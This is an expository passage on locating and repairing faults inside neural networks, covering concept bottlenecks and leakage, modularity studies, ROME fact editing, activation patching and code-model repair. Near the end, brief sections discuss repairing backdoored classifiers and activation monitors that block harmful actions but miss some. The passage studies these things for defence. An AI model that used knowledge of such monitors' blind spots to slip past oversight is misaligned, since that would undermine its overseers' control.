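The best network reached only about half the possible score, and its faithfulness varied by object. Its module for finding objects scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, so an engineer could trust the module's name when the question was about dogs but not when it was about safety pins.

The network also needs enough modules for each to do only its named job. In a version that answered questions about written passages, removing the module that picks the largest number forced the find module to locate the longest touchdown instead of all touchdowns. Training each module on correct answers for its own step made this version more faithful without reducing accuracy. This training also raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3 in a test on types of comparison that were missing from the training data. On questions about pictures, however, the least faithful network tended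 to do best on new kinds of question.

In *Design and independent training of composable and reusable neural modules*, Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernández-Tejera (2021) propose training each module separately, with an interface contract for its output, to keep the modules from depending on one another.

### Human concepts in the middle of a network

A faithful heat map shows an engineer where an error began, but correcting the map might not correct the answer. Concept bottleneck models make that kind of correction their main purpose. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide a network into two parts:

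ĉ = g(x), then ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g turns a picture x into a list of concept values ĉ, and f turns that list into the answer ŷ. The picture can affect the answer only through the list. For knee X-rays, the list has ten entries, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the answer is the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3. For photographs of birds, the list has 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black, and the answer is one of 200 species. The training data include the right concept values as well as the right answers.

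Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

- In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from pictures, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both learn at once by reducing the answer error plus λ times the concept error. The smaller the number λ, the less the concepts matter, and at zero this is ordinary end-to-end training.

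Suppose f calculates severity as 0.6 × spurs + 0.4 × narrowing, with each concept on a scale from 0 to 3. For one X-ray, g gives 2 for spurs and 1 for narrowing, so the severity is 1.6. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets spurs to 0, leaving narrowing at 1. The severity falls to 0.4. She can find and correct the wrong value without knowing anything about the weights inside g.

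This intervention corrects one decision but leaves the weights of g unchanged, so g may make the same mistake with the next X-ray. A lasting repair would mean retraining g, which risks changing its other predictions.

### Accuracy before and after corrections

The bottleneck did not make predictions worse on the knee X-rays, where the ten concepts are the ones radiologists use to decide the grade. It lowered accuracy on the birds by 2 to 7 percentage points.

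| Network | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bird bottlenecks were more accurate than the ordinary network when the background was misleading. In one test, each species appeared against one type of scenery in training and another in testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds, while the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2 per cent.

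Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two concepts reduced the error on the knee X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, because its second part had learned from recorded concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues trained an independent model on the same X-rays and measured an error of 0.44 with no corrections and 0.16 with all ten.

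Corrections also helped in identifying bird species, but this evidence is weaker. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes to clean up inconsistent labels, so a correction supplies a fact about the species, whatever the individual bird looks like. The Alignment Forum post *Universality and Hidden Information in Concept Bottleneck* calls the relationship between attributes and species in this dataset trivial and the gains therefore unsurprising. The evidence is also weaker because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

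The joint model was the most accurate bottleneck for birds, but it did not improve with corrections. For knees, a joint model with a very low λ got slightly worse when the team replaced its concepts with the true ones.

### Leakage

These failures share an explanation called leakage, in which a concept value carries information besides the concept it stands for. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the example of a network that must tell cats from dogs using only the concepts "fur" and "tail". Both animals have fur and a tail, so these concepts alone can't distinguish them. But in joint training, g could learn to output 0.95 for fur and 0.90 for tail for a cat, and the reverse for a dog. Then f can tell them apart by checking which number is larger.

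A person looks at a photograph of a dog, for which the network has correctly answered "dog". The fur value is 0.90, and the person raises it to 1 because the dog has fur. The fur value is now larger than the tail value, so the network's answer changes to "cat", which is wrong even though the person's correction was accurate.

Margeloiu and colleagues tested for leakage by training bottlenecks with a single concept. Predicting the grade from the true value of any one of the ten knee concepts gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80. The joint models with one concept had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten. The single value labelled as one symptom was therefore carrying most of the network's information about the knee.

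Leakage can also occur when g is trained without the final task. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to estimate the probability that a handwritten digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, using pictures that contained no 4s or 5s. A second network then predicted from these two probabilities whether each digit was odd or even. The true labels would have been "no" for every picture, so a network given only those labels could have reached 50 per cent accuracy, but the second network reached 69 per cent. The probability that a digit is a 4 depends on how much it looks like one, which gives some information about which digit it is.

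The average accuracy of the concepts may not reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model got 96.9 per cent of individual attributes right, slightly more than their independent model. When Havasi and colleagues trained a joint model with the same low λ, it identified 82.1 per cent of the birds but got all 112 attributes right in only 0.1 per cent of photographs. Their independent model did so in 48.1 per cent. The joint model got a few attributes wrong in almost every photograph, as one would expect if it used the attributes to signal the species.

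### Attempts to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before passing it to f, which removes the difference between 0.90 and 0.95. Havasi and colleagues found that this alone left the network less accurate than the best leaky models, partly because it predicts each concept separately and can give an animal both fur and scales. They improved it by predicting the concepts one after another, using the earlier predictions to help make each new one. The resulting model identified 81.7 per cent of the birds and got every attribute right in 81.4 per cent of photographs. It also responded to corrections better than any other model they tested, though it took about five times as long to train as the leaky models. Some leakage can remain after rounding, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together reveal a lot about a picture.

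*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps the finer values but penalises any extra information in them during training. Accuracy then rose steadily as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts, and the first few corrections raised it faster than they did with rounded values.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by giving each training picture the concept labels of another picture and retraining the network. The labels keep their usual patterns but contain no information about the picture they are attached to, so a network that still answers well must be getting its information some other way. The paper's own model, which learns how concepts depend on one another, showed no sign of leakage. A "label-free" bottleneck, which doesn't use human concept labels, leaked strongly.

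### When the list of concepts is incomplete

All of these remedies assume that the listed concepts contain the information the network needs, but most lists are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary when concepts are missing. With only 22 bird concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6 per cent of species, while a hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed values to the named ones, identified 73.3 per cent.

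Corrections often have little effect on hybrid models, since f can get what it needs from the unnamed values. To fix this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for answers that are wrong after every predicted concept is replaced with the true one. With this penalty, corrections raised the hybrid's accuracy, and it used the named concepts much as the strict bottleneck did. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five values with the largest weights were the same in both models, compared with only two without the penalty.

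But a person rarely corrects every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, trained hybrid models with 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, correcting all 50 slightly improved the predictions on average, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the average prediction was at some point worse than with no corrections.

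The cause is similar to the one in the example of the camera whose readings were 3 metres too long. The second part of the network learned to use the combinations of named and unnamed values that the first part produces, including its mistakes. Correcting a named value leaves the unnamed ones unchanged, which can create a combination that never occurred in training. The team found that corrections did more harm when the named concepts left out more of what the task required.

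They reduced the harm by correcting random sets of concepts during training and adding a penalty whenever one more correction increased the error:

penalty = max(0, error after the extra correction − error before it)

This cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4 per cent and the average size of the worst harm by 92.6 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 78.2 to 78.1 per cent. The remaining harm is small on average but could be larger for a particular photograph. Someone who corrects only a few concepts still has no guarantee that the answer has improved.

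### Labels and the expert's time

Training a network with named concepts requires data labeled with those concepts. The bird data required about 1.3 million attribute values for 11,788 photographs, and the knee data about 364,000 readings for 36,369 X-rays. Koh and colleagues found that a bottleneck trained on a quarter of the X-rays matched an ordinary network trained on all of them. But the bottleneck needs eleven labels per X-ray (ten readings and the grade), or roughly 100,000 in total, while the ordinary network needs only the grade, or about 36,000. This tradeoff makes sense when finding new patients is harder than getting a few more minutes of a doctor's time.

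Corrections also take an expert's time, so it matters which concept the expert is asked about first. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) uses a policy to choose the next concept to ask about. Such a policy has to weigh how unsure the network is of a concept and how much that concept affects the answer. If a yes-or-no concept has probability p, and switching it from no to yes changes the answer by w, then learning its true value moves the answer by 2p(1 − p)w on average. A concept with p = 0.5 and w = 0.4 gives 0.2, while one with p = 0.95 and w = 1 gives only 0.095. The first is the better one to ask about, even though it affects the answer less, because the network is less sure of it.

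Some questions also take more expertise to answer than others. In the chest X-rays used in that research, anyone can see whether the patient has a support device, but recognising an enlarged heart takes a nurse or physician, and some findings take a radiologist.

### Language models and long sequences of decisions

In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model with a layer of concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much text. Each token the model produces can be traced to concepts, to the prompt and to training data.

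Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how a person could use this after a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives. The person first finds the concepts that contributed to the answer and then suppresses them, without changing any weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives the operation for strengthening a concept. The model has a learned direction K for each concept, and the program adds a step of size γ in that direction to the internal values h:

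h ← h + γ K / ‖K‖

To suppress a concept, the program pushes the values away from it. Researchers can steer ordinary language models in a similar way, but they must first estimate a direction from the trained model. Here, the model already uses the direction to make its predictions.

Unlike a correction to one X-ray, this change can apply to every later answer, so it is closer to a repair. To be local, it would also have to leave harmless answers unchanged, but a model with its concept of explosives suppressed might give worse answers about mining or fireworks. Some of the model's concepts are "unknown" ones that formed during training, so a fault in one of them has no ready-made name.

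Developers can also add named concepts to an existing model. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers started with a sparse autoencoder, the kind of add-on network that Motzkus and Bernhard used on driving systems. They removed its least useful units and added units for named concepts. The new units scored 0.323 for interpretability, compared with 0.084 for the removed units.

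A language model can make hundreds of successive choices in one answer, but most experiments with concept bottlenecks test separate predictions. Havasi and colleagues used hospital records with 796,250 time steps, but their network only scored how ill a patient was at each step, and its scores did not affect what happened next. If a driving network made ten decisions a second and used ten concepts for each decision, a person would have to check 100 values a second, so most corrections would have to be made afterwards, using a log.

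The object classes in Uber's log worked much like a hand-built bottleneck. A log of learned concepts could help investigators in the same way, but only if the concepts don't leak. Otherwise the first wrong value in the log may have had little to do with the crash.

Such a log might also have exposed KataGo's weakness. If David Wu is right that the program miscounts the liberties of circular groups, a network that had to list each group's liberties would have shown the wrong number. But to play at a superhuman level, a bottleneck network would need a nearly complete list of the concepts that matter in Go, and human players, who lose to KataGo, probably can't supply one.

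## Looking for the responsible part inside an ordinary trained network

Engineers choose the parts of neural module networks and concept bottlenecks before training. In an ordinary network, they have to search for any parts that training produced. The second premise of the four-part argument is that no such parts exist. Researchers have tested this premise by looking for clusters in the weights, working out which weights a task needs, and removing groups of units to see what fails.

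### Clusters in the weights

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated each network as a graph. Every neuron is a point, and a line joins two neurons in neighbouring layers. The strength of the line is the size of the weight between them, ignoring its sign. In a good division into clusters X₁, …, X_k, the strong lines are inside clusters and the weak ones run between them. The team scored divisions with the normalised cut, or n-cut:

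n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest of network) / vol(X_i)

W is the total weight of the lines that leave a cluster. The volume, vol, sums the weights of all the lines at each of the cluster's neurons, so lines inside the cluster count twice. Suppose a network has two clusters, with a total weight of 9 inside each and 2 between them. Each cluster's volume is 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If the weight between the clusters were 18, each volume would be 36 and the n-cut would be 1.

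The team used an algorithm that looks for 12 clusters with a low n-cut. Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives roughly the average share of a cluster's weight that crosses its boundary. Because any uneven set of weights clusters to some extent, they also shuffled the weights within each layer and measured the n-cut again.

| Network | Weight crossing boundaries | Same, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 83.5% | 84.7% |
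| Same, with dropout and pruning | 69.6% | 77.1% |
| Small convolutional, handwritten digits | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| VGG-16, photographs | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3, photographs | 24.2% | 24.5% |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, and pruning removed 90 per cent of the weights. All six large image networks tested were more clustered than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled versions, so training arranges the weights to some extent. But in ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, shuffling the weights hardly changes the clustering, so most of it comes from the layout that people designed and the sizes of the weights in each layer.

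Two further experiments suggest why clusters form. Networks that trained on random pictures with random labels and learned nothing were no more clustered than their shuffled versions, but networks that memorised such labels were more clustered. The team also trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side. When the task was to add the digits, which lets a network process each half separately, all five networks were more clustered than every shuffled version. When both halves showed the same digit and the task was to name it, only two of five networks were.

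Little heat passes through the walls of Simon's nearly decomposable building, but even in the pruned network, about 70 per cent of a cluster's weight crosses its boundary. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research, describes trained networks as "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Clustering also uses only the weights, so it doesn't show what any cluster does.

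### Weights that a task needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the task instead. They froze a trained network and gave every weight a switch that either keeps the weight or sets it to zero. They then trained only the switches, on one subtask, to reduce

task error + α Σ l_i

where a higher l_i makes weight i more likely to stay on, and α sets how strongly training favours switching weights off. The weights still on at the end form a "mask" for the subtask. Turning the mask around, so that only the other weights stay on, shows whether the network can do the subtask without them.

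The team looked for specialisation, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply numbers, with the same inputs and outputs for both operations. Its middle layers used largely separate weights for the two operations, so it specialised to some degree.

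In another experiment, a network had to calculate a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The team fed in the pairs one at a time, so one adder would have been enough, but the network learned addition twice. Removing the weights for the first sum cut accuracy on that sum from 100 to 20 per cent, while accuracy on the second was still 94 per cent. A network with memory, which received both pairs together, also learned addition twice. After the same removal, its accuracy was 2 per cent on the first sum and 100 per cent on the second.

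This duplication can both help and hinder repair. An engineer could change one adder without disturbing the other, but if both had the same fault, correcting one would leave the other wrong. Similarly, a network that translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions had weights that it needed only for particular combinations of words, even though one rule covered them all. An engineer who corrected the weights for one combination might have to repeat the repair for the next.

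The same method also found weights in image classifiers that mattered mainly for one class. Removing them greatly reduced accuracy on that class but hardly affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, one classifier labelled pictures of aeroplanes as birds or ships, whose pictures also tend to have blue backgrounds. An engineer could remove weights in this way to learn what a classifier relies on without them.

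### Parts that cut across neurons

A part may not correspond to any set of neurons or weights. Suppose a network needs two quantities, a and b, for two different tasks, and stores them in two neurons:

n₁ = a + b, n₂ = a − b

Later layers recover a as (n₁ + n₂)/2 and b as (n₁ − n₂)/2. Setting either neuron to zero spoils both quantities, so the tasks would seem inseparable in a test that removes neurons. But an engineer can remove a completely and leave b intact by subtracting the average of the two neurons from each, which changes their values to b and −b. The two parts are directions in the space of neuron values, and each direction involves both neurons.

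In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such directions in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks, such as responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus or reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They divided a network's values into a part for each task and a remainder, removed each part in turn, and calculated a score that is high when removing a part hurts performance on its own task but not on the other.

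In networks with softplus neurons, removing whole neurons gave a score of 0.59. In networks with tanh neurons, it gave 0.00, and choosing the neurons better raised that to only 0.08. Allowing the parts to be any set of perpendicular directions raised the tanh score to 0.37, and dropping the perpendicular requirement raised it to 0.47. So the tanh networks were partly modular, although no choice of neurons would have shown it.

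Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, with separate directions for the content and style of a picture and for the grammar and meaning of a sentence. Their evidence is less useful for repair because they checked whether each set of directions grouped the right pictures or sentences together, but didn't remove any directions to see what the models could no longer do. The method also needs examples of the two functions it is meant to separate, and an engineer investigating an unexplained failure may not know which functions to provide examples of.

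A stricter test is whether separate components can replace a whole network. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) built one component for each class by switching off half the units in a copy of a classifier. They use "decompositionality" to mean that the components together give nearly the same answers as the original and differ enough from one another. They compared answers on the fifth of inputs where the classifier was least sure, and allowed up to 10 per cent disagreement. Any two components could share at most half of the units that either one used.

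A language model that sorts texts into 14 topics passed. Its components disagreed with the original on 5.2 per cent of the difficult inputs, and no two shared more than 36 per cent of their units. The same type of model failed on a four-topic news task, with 21.3 per cent disagreement. Both types of image classifier also failed. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models can largely be decomposed and vision models often can't, but one success in two language tasks is little support for the claim about language models.

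Their results also show why accuracy alone is a poor test. A standard pruning method produced components that disagreed with the original on only 1 per cent of difficult inputs, but every component had kept almost exactly the same weights, so the components do not help anyone find a fault.

Both 2026 papers report that whether a network has separable parts depends on the network and the task, and that functions often share neurons. Their results on vision models are compatible, because Lee and colleagues switched whole units on and off, which would miss parts that are directions across many units. The second premise is therefore too strong as a general claim, but none of these studies found parts with the narrow interfaces that make a machine easy to repair. An engineer who wants such interfaces may have to train a network for separation from the start.

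### Tracing and rewriting one fact

Some researchers look for the part behind a single behaviour instead of dividing up the whole network. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) does this for the recall of facts, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. GPT-2, one of the models it studies, is a transformer. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to these numbers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately.

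Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". A program saves all the internal values.
2. In the corrupted run, the program adds random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the program copies one internal value back from the clean run.

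Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run, and 0.6 after the program restores one value. Restoring that value recovers 0.5 of the lost 0.8. The team repeated the third run for every layer and token to map which values matter. The feed-forward blocks in the middle layers stood out at the last token of the subject's name.

They then used this to edit facts. A feed-forward block ends with a table of weights W, which turns one list of numbers, the key k, into another, the value Wk. The key for "Space Needle" is k\*. The team searched for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris", and changed the table so that k\* leads to v\*. Their method is called ROME, for rank-one model editing, because the change is the product of one column u and one row r:

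W′ = W + u rᵀ, where u = v\* − Wk\* and rᵀk\* = 1

Multiplying W′ by k\* gives Wk\* + (v\* − Wk\*) × 1 = v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output changes by u × (rᵀk), so the side effects depend on r.

Suppose keys had only two numbers and the Space Needle's key were (1, 0). The simplest r would then be (1, 0). Another Seattle landmark with the key (0.8, 0.6) would get 80 per cent of the change and might also move to Paris. Choosing r = (1, −4/3) prevents this, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 4/3 = 0. But a third subject with the key (0, 1), which the first r would not have affected, now changes by −4/3 of u. Real keys have thousands of numbers, which makes such conflicts much easier to avoid. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to keep the effect on other keys small on average, but this does not guarantee a small effect on any particular subject.

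In tests on thousands of false facts, Meng and colleagues found that ROME's edits carried over to rewordings and mostly left similar subjects alone. Every other method they tried failed at one or both. Ordinary further training of GPT-J changed every target fact, but it left the model wrong on nearly 90 per cent of questions about similar subjects. ROME's edits also leave a recognisable pattern in the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to find the edited layer, which could help a person check a model's repair history.

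### Where a fact appears to be and where an edit works

ROME's edits generalised best around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to the layers causal tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts. If so, tracing a particular fact should show where to edit it.

Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). For each fact, they compared how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. The tracing results did not help in choosing which layer to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where the fact did not appear to be stored. In one of several variations of the editing task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the layer number alone still predicted success far better.

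The two findings can both be true. Tracing averaged over many facts points to the middle layers, and edits there tend to work well. ROME's standard layer for GPT-J, layer 6, comes from such an average. But an unusual trace for one fact doesn't help an engineer choose a better layer for editing that fact. This is probably because each layer adds its output to the same running list of numbers, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what another layer added.

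*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) treats this result as a reason to test edits directly. Mamba is a language model with a different design from a transformer, so there is even less reason to assume that the layer ROME usually edits is the right one.

A successful edit is weak evidence that the edited component was responsible for the original answer. A mechanic could stop a car from pulling to the left by adjusting the steering, even if the cause was a soft tyre.

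### When removing one component changes nothing

Causal tracing is one form of activation patching, in which a program copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Researchers can restore a component in a failed run or knock it out in a successful one. They often treat the size of the effect as a measure of the component's importance. Nobody reported running this test on KataGo's channels at layer 26.

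A toy model with two components, A and B, shows how the result can mislead. The score is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. In one version of the model, either component is enough to produce the right answer, while the other version needs both.

| Patch | If either is enough | If both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Knock out A alone | Score falls by 0 | Score falls by 1 |
| Knock out B alone | Score falls by 0 | Score falls by 1 |
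| Knock out both | Score falls by 1 | Score falls by 1 |
| Restore A alone in a failed run | Score rises by 1 | Score rises by 0 |

If either part, A or B, is enough on its own, knocking out one at a time suggests that neither matters. If both are needed, each knockout lowers the score by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2 even though the score can fall by only 1 in total. Restoring only A after knocking out both gives the opposite impression, because it recovers the full score in the first case and none of it in the second.

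Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two kinds of patching differ by an interaction term:

knock-out effect = restoring effect + interaction

For A, the interaction is −1 if either component is enough (0 = 1 − 1) and +1 if both are needed (1 = 0 + 1). The interaction measures entanglement, defined as how much A's effect depends on the rest of the model.

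They measured these interactions in the smallest version of GPT-2, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The model's attention blocks contain 144 units called heads, and earlier researchers had identified 26 of them as the circuit for this task. The score is how much more strongly the model predicts the right name than the wrong one.

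Restoring one head in the tenth layer raised the score by 2.58, more than any other head. Knocking out the same head lowered the score by only 0.29, because the interaction was −2.28. When heads are ranked by knock-out effects instead of restoration effects, this head drops from first place to twelfth, and four backup heads drop from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

Ranking heads by restoring them has the opposite weakness. Nine heads that help the model detect the repeated name have almost no effect when restored alone, because the later heads that use their output are still processing the corrupted sentence. Ranking heads by knocking them out places all nine in the top 26.

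Groups of heads interact too. Knocking out the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75, and knocking out the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. If these effects added, knocking out all 144 would lower the score by 6.19, but it lowered it by only 3.68. Once the circuit is gone, the other heads push the model towards the wrong name, so removing them raises the score by 1.08.

One backup head hurts the score in the intact model but helps when the main heads are missing. An engineer who removed it to improve performance would lose a safeguard without noticing. Finding such cases requires testing heads in combination, and 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

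Interactions matter less when the two runs are nearly the same. In a task where the sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, both kinds of patching ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. In a medium-sized GPT-2 on the name task, the correlation was 0.15. Using similar sentences doesn't fully solve the problem, because with a closer pair for the name task, some of the heads that detect repetition dropped out of the results. Researchers can at least compare the two kinds of patching, since a large difference suggests that a component's importance depends on the others.

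### Repairing a model that writes outdated code

Programming libraries change, but a model keeps writing code for the versions it saw in training. For example, a new release may remove a function's "loop" option, and a model that still passes it produces code that fails. *Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses faults like this to examine the common assumption in model repair that the neurons to blame for a failure are also the ones to change.

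They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to the model's preference between the wrong token and the right one. Separately, they calculated the smallest repair that would correct the answer and noted which neurons accounted for most of it. The top neurons on the two lists overlapped by only 0.15 to 0.20, on a scale where 1 means identical lists and chance gives about 0.02. Across 1,332 repairs, the overlap never exceeded 0.29.

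A neuron's contribution is its activity k times c · w, where w is what the neuron writes and c · w is how far that favours the right token. Suppose two neurons both have an activity of 2, but c · w is 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second. The first contributes 1 and the second contributes nothing. Changing what either neuron writes so that c · w rises by 0.5 adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the model's preference for the right token. Both are therefore equally good places for a repair, but only the first would appear on a list of neurons that influenced the answer.

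Their repair method, ASTRA, still uses the contribution scores to choose neurons, then calculates a change that corrects all the wrong tokens at once. They compared it with AlphaEdit, STAR and low-rank adaptation on 1,330 tasks in Python and Rust, using three models. AlphaEdit derives from ROME and is designed to preserve existing knowledge. STAR, like ASTRA, changes neurons it identifies as responsible for the failure. Low-rank adaptation trains a small set of extra weights without trying to locate the fault. The researchers also repaired a separate set of problems and, after each repair, measured how closely the model's output matched correct code on 32 unrelated problems.

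| Method | Repaired tasks passed | Change elsewhere, 1B model | Change elsewhere, 8B model | Change elsewhere, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20.1% | – | – | – |
| Low-rank adaptation | 35.8% | −0.2% | +0.1% | −2.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 38.7% | −10.8% | −1.4% | −4.8% |
| STAR | 48.4% | −1.7% | +0.2% | −1.6% |
| ASTRA | 66.7% | −4.1% | −0.1% | −2.0% |

The number in each model's name is its approximate size in billions of weights. ASTRA caused more damage in the smallest model, where the same repair changes a larger share of the neurons.

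Choosing neurons carefully helped in some models more than others. On the 8B model, ASTRA passed 75.9 per cent of a subset of tasks when it chose neurons using its own scores, and about 54 per cent when it used either of two gradient-based scores. On the 9B model, the choice of score made no significant difference. Low-rank adaptation also did nearly as well as ASTRA on Python tasks with that model, at 45.2 against 47.3 per cent, so a good repair doesn't always require finding the fault first.

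ASTRA's success fell by 34.2 percentage points when the wrong tokens were corrected one after another instead of together. An average repair had to correct between 85 and 293 tokens across four wordings of the same prompt, depending on the model and language. Many of these tokens relied on the same neurons, and each correction disturbed earlier ones. Such interactions make a fault harder to repair as well as harder to find.

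The success rates are probably higher than a software team would see in practice. The repair used a correct solution to a reworded version of the test task, so a model could pass by learning that solution without learning to use the new function in other programs. Every repair also started from the original model, so the study did not test what happens when repairs accumulate, as they would in a model that a company maintains for years. Gu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which long series of edits degraded models' general abilities.

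Repair can also start from a comparison with a healthy model. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs image classifiers with backdoors, which are hidden patterns that make a classifier give an answer chosen by an attacker. The program feeds the same picture, containing the hidden pattern, to a clean model and a faulty one, and finds the layers and then the neurons whose contributions differ most. It then searches for new weights for those neurons only. The repairs typically lower accuracy on normal pictures by less than 2 percentage points. But someone who has a clean model could often just use it, and for most faults, including KataGo's, no clean version exists.

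### Monitoring without a complete explanation

Activation patching and causal tracing are methods from interpretability, the study of how a network's internal calculations produce its behaviour. In December 2026, the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic decided to shift its focus from complete explanation to nearer-term safety tools, as Jack Lindsey describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026).

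A safety tool can help without anyone finding the component at fault. For example, a monitor could read a model's internal activity while it runs. If it detects that the model is about to do something harmful, a program can block that action without changing any weights, much as a few lines of code stopped KataGo from passing too early. The fault remains in the model, though, and unlike the KataGo rule, a monitor can only estimate what the model is doing, so it will miss some harmful actions and block some harmless ones.

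## Training networks to have separable parts

Researchers who looked for separable parts in ordinary networks found some separation, but not the narrow interfaces that make a machine easy to repair. Others have changed the training to encourage separable parts with narrow interfaces.

### A price on long connections

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained networks to move around a small grid in three tasks. The first is to reach the correct one of two keys, the second is to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and the third is a three-dimensional version of the second, which adds steps forward and backward. The network has up to 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 only if it succeeds.

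The team gave every neuron a position on an imaginary sheet. Training then had to reduce an extra cost, which depends on each weight w and the distance d between the neurons it connects:

cost = λ Σ log(1 + (d − d_s)|w|)

Here λ sets how much the penalty matters, and the constant d_s adjusts the balance between length and strength. If d − d_s is 1, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39, while a single weight of 2 has a penalty of log 3 ≈ 1.10. Training therefore favours a few strong, short connections. From time to time, the training program also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer if that lowers the penalty. This makes useful connections easier to keep without changing what the network computes.

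As λ increased, the networks split by direction of movement. One group of neurons took in the horizontal positions of objects and controlled steps left and right, while another took in the vertical positions and controlled steps up and down. In the obstacle tasks, the groups eventually became fully independent. In the key task, both groups kept using the input that identifies the right key, because both need it.

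To find the groups automatically, the team started with the Louvain algorithm, which groups points that are more strongly connected to each other than expected by chance. They then merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of two scores, isolation and alignment. Isolation is the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside the group. Alignment measures how well the groups match a separate grouping of neurons that tend to be active together.

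To test what each module does, the researchers effectively disabled it by setting all its weights to −50, then recorded 10,000 episodes. In one network for the key task, this cut the number of up and down moves by 95 per cent. In a network for the three-dimensional obstacle task, disabling one module cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. The program reached its goal less often in the obstacle tasks, but the share of moves that ended in failure did not rise, so the remaining modules still worked sensibly. Separation was less complete in a network with a weaker penalty, where disabling one module cut moves along its axis by 91 per cent and disabling the other cut them by only 42 per cent.

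Reversing the sign of every weight in a module did much more harm than disabling it. In the key task, up and down moves normally led to 37 successes for every failure. The ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module disabled and to 1 to 103 with its signs reversed.

By the time modules first appeared, the success rate had fallen by 11.4 and 12.5 per cent in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8 per cent in the key task. Training took 17 per cent longer, but the finished networks had about a tenth as many weights or fewer.

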